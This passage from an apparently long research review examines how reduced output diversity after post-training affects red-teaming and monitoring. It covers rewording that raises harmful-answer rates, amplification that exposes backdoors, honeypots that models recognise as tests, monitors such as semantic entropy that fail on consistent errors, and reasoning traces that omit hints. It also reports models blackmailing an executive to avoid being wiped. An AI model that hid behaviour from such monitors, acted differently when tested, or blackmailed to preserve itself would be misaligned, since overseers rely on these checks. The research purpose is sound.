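| 10 prompts, 10 answers each | 10% | 63% |
| 1 prompt, 100 answers | 1% | 63% |

If the tester uses a new prompt every time, it makes no difference that one model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. More generally, let p be the probability that an answer to a given prompt is harmful, and let μ be the average of p over all prompts. The chance that k answers to one random prompt are all harmless is the average of (1 − p)^k, and the chance that the answers to k random prompts, one each, are all harmless is (1 − μ)^k. The first chance is at least as large as the second because (1 − p)^k is convex in p. For the same number of answers, new prompts are therefore at least as likely as repeats to reveal a harmful answer.

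Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can still be worthwhile when good prompts are hard to find. Angell and colleagues note that automated searches for harmful prompts often draw only one answer per prompt, and that they might need fewer prompts if they drew more answers from each.

Uniform refusals also give a tester fewer clues about where to search next. If a wording has a one-in-ten chance of producing a harmful response, 20 samples have an 88% chance of including at least one. If two wordings have chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion, 20 samples of each will almost certainly all be refusals, and the tester can't tell which wording is more promising.

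A failure is much easier to reproduce when it happens often. If a prompt causes a failure every time, a colleague can confirm it with one attempt, and one harmless answer after a repair shows that something has changed. If the failure occurs once in a thousand attempts, confirming it and checking the repair each take about 3,000 attempts, by the rule of three.

### How much can ordinary rewording matter?

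A model that nearly always refuses one version of a request may often comply with another. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, xAI's Grok-3 wrote 25 neutral versions of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. It refused to reword the other four, which involved biological risks. The rewordings were meant to resemble different users asking for the same thing, without trying to trick the model. The researchers used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each version.

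Rewording a request often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two randomly chosen requests and, for each model, the most harmful of the 25 rewordings.

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belittling someone because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
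| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that a tester who repeated the original request about xenophobia to Llama would need about 5 million attempts for an even chance of a harmful answer. With the rewording most likely to produce one, three attempts would be enough.

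Plain sampling supports the larger of these estimates. In the test with 100 answers per request, the most harmful rewording raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen, similar to the rise already described for Llama.

These comparisons set one original wording against the worst of 25 alternatives, so some increase would be likely even if the originals were typical. They show how widely the wordings differ, but not that the originals were unusually safe. Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. In a request about disputing a card payment, the original user admitted wanting to trick the shop, but the rewording left this out, and a model might reasonably be more willing to answer the milder version.

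Angell and colleagues also tested whether results from some wordings could predict the worst result from others. If F(τ) is the share of wordings with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of wordings have a harm probability above 10%, for example, 100 new wordings have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and the predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predictions for new requests could be less accurate.

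The experiment did not include base models, so it cannot show whether post-training makes models more sensitive to wording. But it does show that a tester who gets the same refusal 100 times has learned little about how the model would respond if the request were reworded.

### Did RLHF make models harder for people to red-team?

Early evidence from human testers comes from Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At Anthropic, they collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get harmful replies from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four versions of each size:

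- a plain language model
- a model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the tester only the two that a preference model ranked least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

The RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other versions showed no trend with size. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to red-team at every size, although they often avoided harm by being evasive.

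The finding about size is based on harmlessness scores from a preference model, which may have favoured both RLHF and rejection sampling. RLHF had trained the models to score highly on the same kind of preference model, and rejection sampling had used it to choose replies. About 80% of the attempts also came from around 50 workers, so the results depend heavily on their tactics.

Rejection sampling can make a system harder to red-team without making the underlying model less diverse. Suppose half of the underlying model's replies to a prompt are harmful and the preference model ranks them perfectly. A tester would see a harmful reply only if at least 15 of the 16 sampled replies were harmful, which has a probability of about 1 in 3,900.

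Ganguli and colleagues showed testers two randomly sampled replies at every turn to give them twice as many opportunities to catch a harmful one. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two is. But if a model always gives the same reply to a given prompt, the second reply adds nothing. This design may therefore have made varied models look easier to attack than uniform ones with the same average harm rate. The researchers did not report output diversity, so it is unclear from their results how much of the RLHF models' resistance came from more uniform replies.

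### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring back the lost variety

Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random, but it does not undo what post-training changed. The sampler divides every token's score by the temperature, which does not change how the tokens rank. A token that post-training moved from first place to tenth stays tenth at any temperature.

Temperature also affects every position in the text, including those where only one token makes sense. In an invented example, a model chooses between two good openings with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. Later, halfway through a word, the one token that completes it correctly has a probability of 99%, and 100,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 1% equally.

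| Temperature | Chance of the rarer good opening | Chance of completing the word correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 32% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% |

The text turns to nonsense long before the two openings become equally likely. Top-p truncation at 0.95 could remove many of the wrong tokens, but it would also remove the rarer opening at all three temperatures.

Experiments show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), an OLMo model matched the entropy of its training data at a temperature of about 1.9, but less of its text fell within the range of that data than the real continuations did, and an independent language model gave its text a lower probability. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen models that wrote comments on news stories. The tuned models' comments varied much less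 in meaning, and raising the temperature eventually made the text incoherent. The paper's method samples a brief plan for the comment at a higher temperature, then writes the comment from that plan at a lower one.

Within the usual range, temperature has a small effect on output diversity compared with training. Karouzos and colleagues found that lowering the Olmo 3 base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to the 0.6 used in their main tests reduced embedding distance by 11%, although they also changed top-p. SFT reduced it by 62% in the Think line.

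Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries. Ziaei fine-tuned two models on survey answers with DPO, and their answers were less spread out than people's. For a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and raised the spread from 50% to 51% of the human level. For a smaller Qwen model, it changed 7.1% of the answers and raised the spread from 62% to 65%. These results suggest that greedy decoding explains little of the narrow spread. Higher temperatures might still widen it, but Ziaei did not test any above 1.

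Asking for variety also has limits. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested asking tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing a story, or to write several different stories in one reply. The stories were still much less varied than those of the base models.

A higher temperature can still help a red-teamer find rare failures. If a harmful answer depends on an opening token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a temperature of 1.5 raises that to about 1 in 465, assuming there is only one alternative token. The red-teamer then needs to repeat the prompt at the settings real users have.

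### Amplifying what a training stage changed

Logit diff amplification is a more selective way to make rare behaviour common. It compares a model before and after a stage of training, exaggerates the difference and samples from the result. The interpretability company Goodfire introduced it in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. It works one token at a time:

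1. Give both models the same prompt and record each one's logit, or raw score, for every possible next token.
2. Subtract the earlier model's score for each token from the later model's score.
3. Multiply this difference by a chosen strength, α, and add it to the later model's score.
4. Convert the new scores to probabilities, sample a token, add it to the text and repeat.

As a formula:

Amplified score = score after + α · (score after − score before)

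When α is 0, this is the later model. The next table shows how an α of 1 affects a rare token with a single ordinary alternative. In all three cases, the rare token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after training.

| Effect of training on the rare token | Before | After | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| No change | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
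| Less common | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million |

A higher temperature would raise the probability equally in all three cases. Amplification raises it only where training had already done so.

Goodfire tested this in three settings:

| Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
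| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A backdoored model's hidden phrase, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the medical experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked an unrelated question about a difficult marriage. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, with the largest increases when little of the data was bad. The published examples of answers that the judge labelled harmful range in severity from advice to get a gun to a mild suggestion to build a friendship with the husband first.

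The reinforcement learning experiment used OLMo 2 1B and a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. Before this training, the model refused all 50,000 times. After the full run, it complied about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling showed no compliance, but amplification already revealed the change. A developer could use this as an early warning. However, the published result covers only one request, so it does not show how often amplification would give a false alarm about behaviour that never appears in the finished model.

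The backdoored model was meant to repeat a hateful phrase only when its prompt contained a specific trigger. Amplification exposed the phrase on ordinary prompts, so nobody had to know the trigger. This worked because the backdoor was imperfect, and the model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a model with a perfect backdoor would never do so, and calls for better test models.

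Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, which other tests must then confirm and measure. The amplified rates are not estimates of how often users would see a behaviour.

### Amplification in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company used amplification before releasing the model in September 2025. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier version from the same training run. The prompts included honeypots, artificial scenarios that seem to give a model a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

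Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than earlier models that a honeypot looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent, and they often came earlier in the response. In one case, only the amplified model mentioned a test. Anthropic took such examples as a sign that the model may recognise some tests without saying so. The amplified model was also blunter, which Anthropic attributed to training against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

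A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would be hard to red-team, however many answers the tester samples. Anthropic tested this separately by suppressing internal representations related to recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally misbehaved on none of 100 honeypot prompts, but suppressing some of these representations raised the rate to as much as 8% or 9%. Changes of similar size in ten random directions produced no misbehaviour. The highest rate was still below Claude Sonnet 4's ordinary rate of about 11%, and the effect was smaller or absent in other kinds of test. Recognising tests therefore explained some of the good behaviour but probably not all of it.

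### Finding changes without sampling from an amplified model

Choosing α can be difficult. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that if training raised a token's score but left it very improbable, the α needed to make it appear may turn the rest of the text into nonsense. They instead compare the model's token scores before and after fine-tuning on ordinary web text, without generating anything. At each position, they list the tokens whose scores rose most, then find the tokens that appear on these lists most often. A model fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text.

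This approach suits low-diversity models because it uses scores for tokens that sampling would almost never produce. On models with implanted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. An AI agent investigating other fine-tuned models described the purpose of their training more accurately when it had the list of words. A tester with the list still has to find a prompt that brings out the behaviour.

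*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on AuditBench, a set of 56 models implanted with 14 kinds of behaviour and trained not to confess to them. One method keeps only the dominant pattern in the difference between two models' weights. It improved greatly on earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents, but barely improved on the baseline for models trained on transcripts. The other method amplifies differences in token scores, as Goodfire's does, and performed about as well as the first. It also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

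### What model comparison can miss

Comparing two models cannot reveal a behaviour that is equally common in both. If a base model learned a harmful behaviour from its pretraining text and SFT did not change how often it occurs, comparing the model before and after SFT will not reveal it. Comparing two releases will also miss a fault that the later one inherited unchanged from the earlier one.

Amplification can even hide a behaviour that training made rarer, as in the last row of the three-case table. To find what safety training suppressed, a tester has to amplify in the opposite direction, as Reichherzer and colleagues do in ALE.

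The direction also affects output diversity. If SFT raised the probability of one of two good openings from 50% to 95%, amplifying that change with an α of 1 raises the probability to 99.7%, which narrows the output further. Amplification helps a tester find what training added, but it does not restore the answers that training made less common.

Comparing unrelated models can reveal some behaviours that a before-and-after comparison misses. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a way to compare the internal features of models with different architectures. Researchers found a feature that controlled censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they suppressed the feature, Qwen became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But a single comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a few may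 matter for safety, and it would not single out a fault that both models share. The researchers had not yet applied the tool to frontier models.

Outside testers often cannot use any of these methods. Goodfire's version needs the scores for every possible next token from two models with the same vocabulary, and the tool for different architectures needs access to the models' internals. Testers who see only a finished model's answers have to rely on varying their prompts and repeating those that still produce different answers.

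## Is a low-diversity model easier to monitor?

A low-diversity model is easier to monitor for outputs that break its usual pattern, but harder to monitor with methods that treat disagreement between answers as a warning. Researchers have tested the advantage mainly by checking whether a provider has changed a model. Those tests did not look for harmful behaviour, so the benefit for safety monitoring is still unproven.

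### When departures stand out

A monitor can keep a record of a model's normal outputs and flag anything unlike them. If those outputs vary less, the monitor raises fewer false alarms. Suppose a low-diversity model and a high-diversity model each give a million answers, and 100 of each model's answers are harmful and look unusual. If 0.01% of the low-diversity model's harmless answers also look unusual, the monitor raises about 200 alarms, and half of them are real. If 5% of the high-diversity model's harmless answers look unusual, it raises about 50,100 alarms, and only about one in 500 is real. A small team could read all 200 alarms but not all 50,100.

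The advantage disappears when a harmful output looks normal, such as a program with a subtle security flaw among thousands of ordinary programs. For any monitor that sees only outputs, there is a limit:

Share of harmful outputs flagged ≤ share of normal outputs flagged + TV

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the normal and harmful distributions give to the same set of outputs. If harmful outputs closely resemble normal ones, TV is near zero and the monitor does little better than flagging at random. A narrow baseline helps only if it increases this distance.

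The record may also stay broad after post-training. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to different prompts much less than variety among answers to the same prompt, and real users send many different prompts. A narrow baseline should therefore help most when a monitor sends the same prompts repeatedly, as researchers do to detect changes in a model.

### Detecting that a served model has changed

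Most people use large models through an online service and cannot see which version is running. An auditor who approves a model has to assume that the provider keeps serving it. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

If a model always answers a prompt with A and its replacement always answers with B, a single answer reveals the swap. Smaller changes are harder to see, because they may shift the probabilities without changing the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked out which prompts reveal them best. For two competing tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p at temperature t, their result reduces to

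Evidence per sample ∝ d² · p(1 − p)/t²

Here d is a small change in the gap between the two tokens' scores. At temperature 1, p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the tokens are tied and 0.0099 if their probabilities are 99% and 1%. A tester would need about 25 times as many samples to detect the same small change in the second case. As the temperature approaches zero, the evidence per sample grows without limit if the tokens are tied and falls to zero if one token scores higher. Low diversity on a prompt therefore makes a small change harder to detect from the text.

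The researchers built a monitor on this result. It sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token, which the researchers call border inputs. It samples each border input 50 times as a reference, then regularly checks five of them with three samples each. Low diversity on ordinary prompts does not eliminate border inputs. The researchers searched 131 commercial services and found at least one border input in 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thoroughly they searched.

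The monitor was tested on nine instruction-tuned models altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The monitor reached 0.9 at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the next best method that saw only text reached 0.61 at that price. On 53 commercial services over 23 days, the monitor found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed that the provider had redirected a Mistral model to a different one.

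A monitor that can see token probabilities does not need a near-tie. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages:

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

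It then shuffles the two sets of requests many times to see how often chance alone produces an S this large. Across 290 altered models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

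Other methods compare longer texts. *You've Changed* (2025) tests whether features such as word count have shifted. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a service's answers with those from the published weights of the same model. It reports that some services' answers differed more from those of the published weights than a different model's answers would have.

None of these results shows that a monitor would notice harmful behaviour. The fine-tuning in the log-probability tests used ordinary conversations, and a detected change could just as well come from a safety improvement or new hardware. The tests also did not compare models with high and low output diversity. Their clearest use in safety is helping an auditor notice when earlier results may no longer apply.

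### When ten wrong answers agree

Some monitors depend on variation between answers. The best known uses semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect "confabulations", false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

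The method samples several answers, usually ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a second language model. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simplest version of the formula:

Semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, the semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats, and the monitor warns that the model may be guessing. If all ten answers are wrong in the same way, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. Ten identical right answers also give 0, so the score cannot distinguish a consistently wrong model from a consistently right one.

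The same problem affects checks on individual claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 answers by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy across the three groups. If all 25 support a false claim, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if the claim were true. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, majority voting also could not correct errors that most of the answers shared.

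Semantic entropy remains useful after post-training. Farquhar and colleagues mostly tested chat and instruction-tuned models, and found an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task. Ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.691. The models still varied enough in their mistakes for the method to work on trivia, biology and other subjects. Farquhar and colleagues also warned that the method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

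Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects such errors. They called an error self-consistent if a greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all gave the same wrong meaning. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because answers that all share one meaning have zero semantic entropy, and no correct answer can score lower. More worryingly, as Qwen and Llama models grew, inconsistent errors became much less common, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors was therefore undetectable by this kind of monitor. The study did not include base models, so it does not show whether post-training caused those errors.

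### How often do answers collapse into one group?

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, looked for the cause in post-training. Liu sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and counted how often all ten fell into a single group. The main method grouped answers if they shared at least 40% of the distinct pairs of adjacent characters in the two texts. All ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of questions with this method, and for 79% when Liu grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead.

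On the 40% of questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, because the formula gives all these questions the same score. Sampling ten answers instead of seven did not change this share. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five answers to each, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share from 62% to 38%.

The size of the problem depends heavily on how one groups the answers. Grouping by character pairs put all ten answers in one group for 28.5% of the first 200 questions. Grouping by two-way implication, as Farquhar and colleagues do, gave only 6% to 9%. Liu argues that the implication models wrongly separate paraphrases, which is plausible for answers that add different details to the same point. But the embedding figures are also unstable, falling from 95.5% to 18% on 200 questions as the similarity threshold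 rose from 0.70 to 0.95. In another check, two embedding models each put all the answers in one group on most of 50 questions, but their group counts per question had a correlation of just 0.03. Liu treats this check as independent confirmation, although the low correlation means that the models barely agreed on which questions had more varied answers.

The main test also inflated the figure by cutting answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's answers fell into a single group 32% of the time with that limit, 10% with a limit of 100 tokens and 8% with 200. Some of this drop comes from the measure, because longer texts share fewer character pairs even when they make the same point. The base model's share was near zero at every length.

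Uniform answers also explain only part of why semantic entropy failed on TruthfulQA. When answers were grouped by character pairs, its AUROC was 0.548 across all 790 questions and only 0.572 on those with more than one group. When answers were grouped by implication, its AUROC on the 200 questions was between 0.50 and 0.51, even though more than 90% of them had several groups. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for a method designed to catch arbitrary errors because it focuses on misconceptions.

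### Large differences between training recipes

Liu then used character pairs to compare models on the same 200 questions. The first two rows of the table compare a base model with its post-trained version, and the last six show two other base models at different stages of training.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
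| Qwen3-14B post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral 7B base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| The same after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| The same after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| The same after SFT (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| The same after DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

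Post-training made Qwen's answers much more uniform, but most of the other models kept nearly all of their variety by this measure. The final Tulu 3 model's answers all fell into a single group on one question in 200. A monitor based on disagreement could therefore fail often on one post-trained model and rarely on another. Liu advises checking the share of single-group questions on each model before relying on such a monitor.

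Liu also concludes that DPO, rather than SFT, causes the collapse, but the figures support this only weakly. In the Zephyr line, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at SFT as at DPO, and in Tulu 3 it rose after DPO and reinforcement learning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports strong similarity in meaning already after SFT in both Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. That study used embeddings and open-ended prompts, so the two studies may be measuring different kinds of uniformity in Tulu 3.

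### What token probabilities still show

Token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, can be calculated from a single answer. It can show doubt that does not appear in the sampled text. Suppose a model gives a wrong name a probability of 98% and the right one 2%. There is an 82% chance that ten sampled answers will all contain the wrong name, so semantic entropy will usually be zero. The entropy at that token is 0.098 nats, about 100 times what it would be if the model gave the wrong name a probability of 99.99%.

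On TruthfulQA questions whose answers all fell into one group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, meaning that entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time. Across all the questions, its AUROC was 0.599, similar to that of a method that compares a greedy answer with five sampled ones.

High token entropy is a weak sign that an answer is wrong, and the relationship sometimes reverses. In half of the 24 question categories that Liu compared, wrong answers tended to have lower token entropy than right ones. Each category had only about 14 questions, so chance may explain part of the split. The signal was also weaker in larger models. In a comparison of three models, the AUROC was 0.622 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.490, slightly worse than guessing, for Qwen3-14B. Asking a model whether its own answer was true gave an even lower AUROC of 0.427,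 because it replied "true" about 90% of the time.

Token entropy worked better on mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, the highest entropy at any token separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.724. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of these problems, and 93.2% of the half with the lowest entropy. But wrong solutions tended to be longer, so a monitor could have caught more errors by counting tokens. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.849, and adding entropy barely improved it.

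In the Zephyr measurements, average token entropy fell by 34%, from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 after DPO, while the average number of groups fell by only 14%. These results do not show what Liu suggests, that token entropy remains informative because post-training reduces variety between answers more than uncertainty within them. The simpler explanation is that token probabilities contain more information than a handful of samples, even after the probabilities become more concentrated.

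*Semantic Energy* (2025) combines the two approaches by grouping sampled answers and then using the model's raw token scores, which can differ even when all the answers are in one group. Liu puts its reported improvement over semantic entropy in such cases at about 13%.

### Reading internal activations

A developer can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from these activations, which avoids sampling several answers each time. However, the training target is still zero when the model always repeats the same wrong answer, so the probe would learn to treat these errors as confident answers.

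Tan and colleagues instead trained probes on answers labelled right or wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same collection, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. This was far better than semantic entropy, but below the probes' 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied. The probes' scores on self-consistent errors generally fell further when the test questions came from a different collection.

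Tan and colleagues had a second model process each answer, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined its score with that of the probe on the original model. This raised scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen itself. Someone who can see only a model's answers could therefore probe an open model instead, provided the two models do not share the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

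| Signal | Access needed | When every sampled answer is the same wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several answers | Zero, the same as for repeated right answers |
| Token entropy | One answer and its token probabilities | Weak on factual questions |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | Internal activations and labelled examples | Useful, but weaker than on varied errors |
| Probe on a second model | One answer, an open model and labelled examples | Useful if the second model does not share the error |

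All of these methods detect factual or mathematical mistakes. A model that knowingly did something harmful might show no uncertainty, and these results do not establish that a probe for wrong answers would detect the harmful act.

### Does one reasoning trace stand for the model's reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this text, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace. But the model could have written a different trace for the same prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one trace is not enough to show what caused a decision. They cut a trace at a chosen sentence, sample many continuations from that point and compare the outcomes.

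They applied it to a test in which an AI assistant reads company emails revealing that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their traces may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

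A model may express a deleted idea again later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. Ideas about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the outcomes, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. A monitor that read one trace and took the statement about self-preservation as the motive would probably have been wrong, although the researchers caution that their method cannot rule out a motive that the model never writes down.

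A trace can also omit something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and picked 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model write the rest. The model reached the hinted answer more often as the copied opening got longer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small steps, so a monitor might find no single false statement to flag.

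Reading more reasoning traces sometimes reveals that a hint influenced the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions a hint that changed the answer. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance was close to 90% for a small Gemma model at k = 16. If the rate were the same for every question, each trace would have only about a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. For two Llama models the figure stayed below 50%, and more samples barely helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. Even when one trace mentions the hint, the traces that omit it are still incomplete, which limits how much extra sampling helps monitoring.

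Newer reasoning models mention hints more often, but not reliably. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models, which acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A trace may also contain a faulty argument for a correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies this using synthetic maths problems in which a program can check every step, and warns against treating a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer.

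If post-training makes reasoning traces more uniform, any single trace would be more typical of the model, but a typical trace could still leave out the real cause of the answer. It is also unclear how uniform traces become, since the Olmo 3 diversity figures cover only final answers.

Resampling takes too much compute for most live monitoring, since 100 continuations for each sentence of a 50-sentence trace would mean generating 5,000. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) samples continuations only at selected points to track how the probabilities of different answers change. Both methods work only when outcomes vary. For a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because its decisions varied, and kept eight prompts that produced both yes and no decisions. If a model reached the same decision in every continuation, resampling would show an effect of zero for every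 sentence, and the monitor could not tell which sentences mattered.

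## What happens when the AI systems doing the checking have also lost diversity?

AI systems now write test prompts, run audits and judge the results, and most of them have been post-trained. If they have also lost diversity, they tend to look for the same failures and overlook the same others. Ten such checkers may find far fewer failures than ten independent ones.

### Test generators that repeat what works

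Developers can train one language model to write prompts that make another misbehave, using reinforcement learning that rewards each success. The reward is no higher for a new kind of test than for an old one. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, and two prompt-writing models each run 1,000 tests on it. One causes 900 failures, all through the same weakness, while the other causes 200, spread evenly across all ten. The first earns more reward even though it reveals only one weakness.

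OpenAI researchers described this problem early. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that reinforcement learning makes a generator repeat nearly identical successful prompts, while a model given only a few examples writes more varied prompts that rarely succeed.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the narrowing step by step as a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to write prompts that drew harmful answers from a smaller Phi-4 model. At each of 24 updates, the Qwen2.5 model wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests and earned a reward only for those that worked. The Phi-4 model meanwhile learned to refuse the successful prompts. On 26 other requests, Tava then measured the embedding distance between prompts written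 for the same request and compared it with the distance for the Qwen2.5 model before this training.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Diversity kept among prompts of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| First prompt succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First prompt succeeds, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The success rates are for the original Phi-4 model, before it learned to refuse. Part of the lost diversity reflects longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings.

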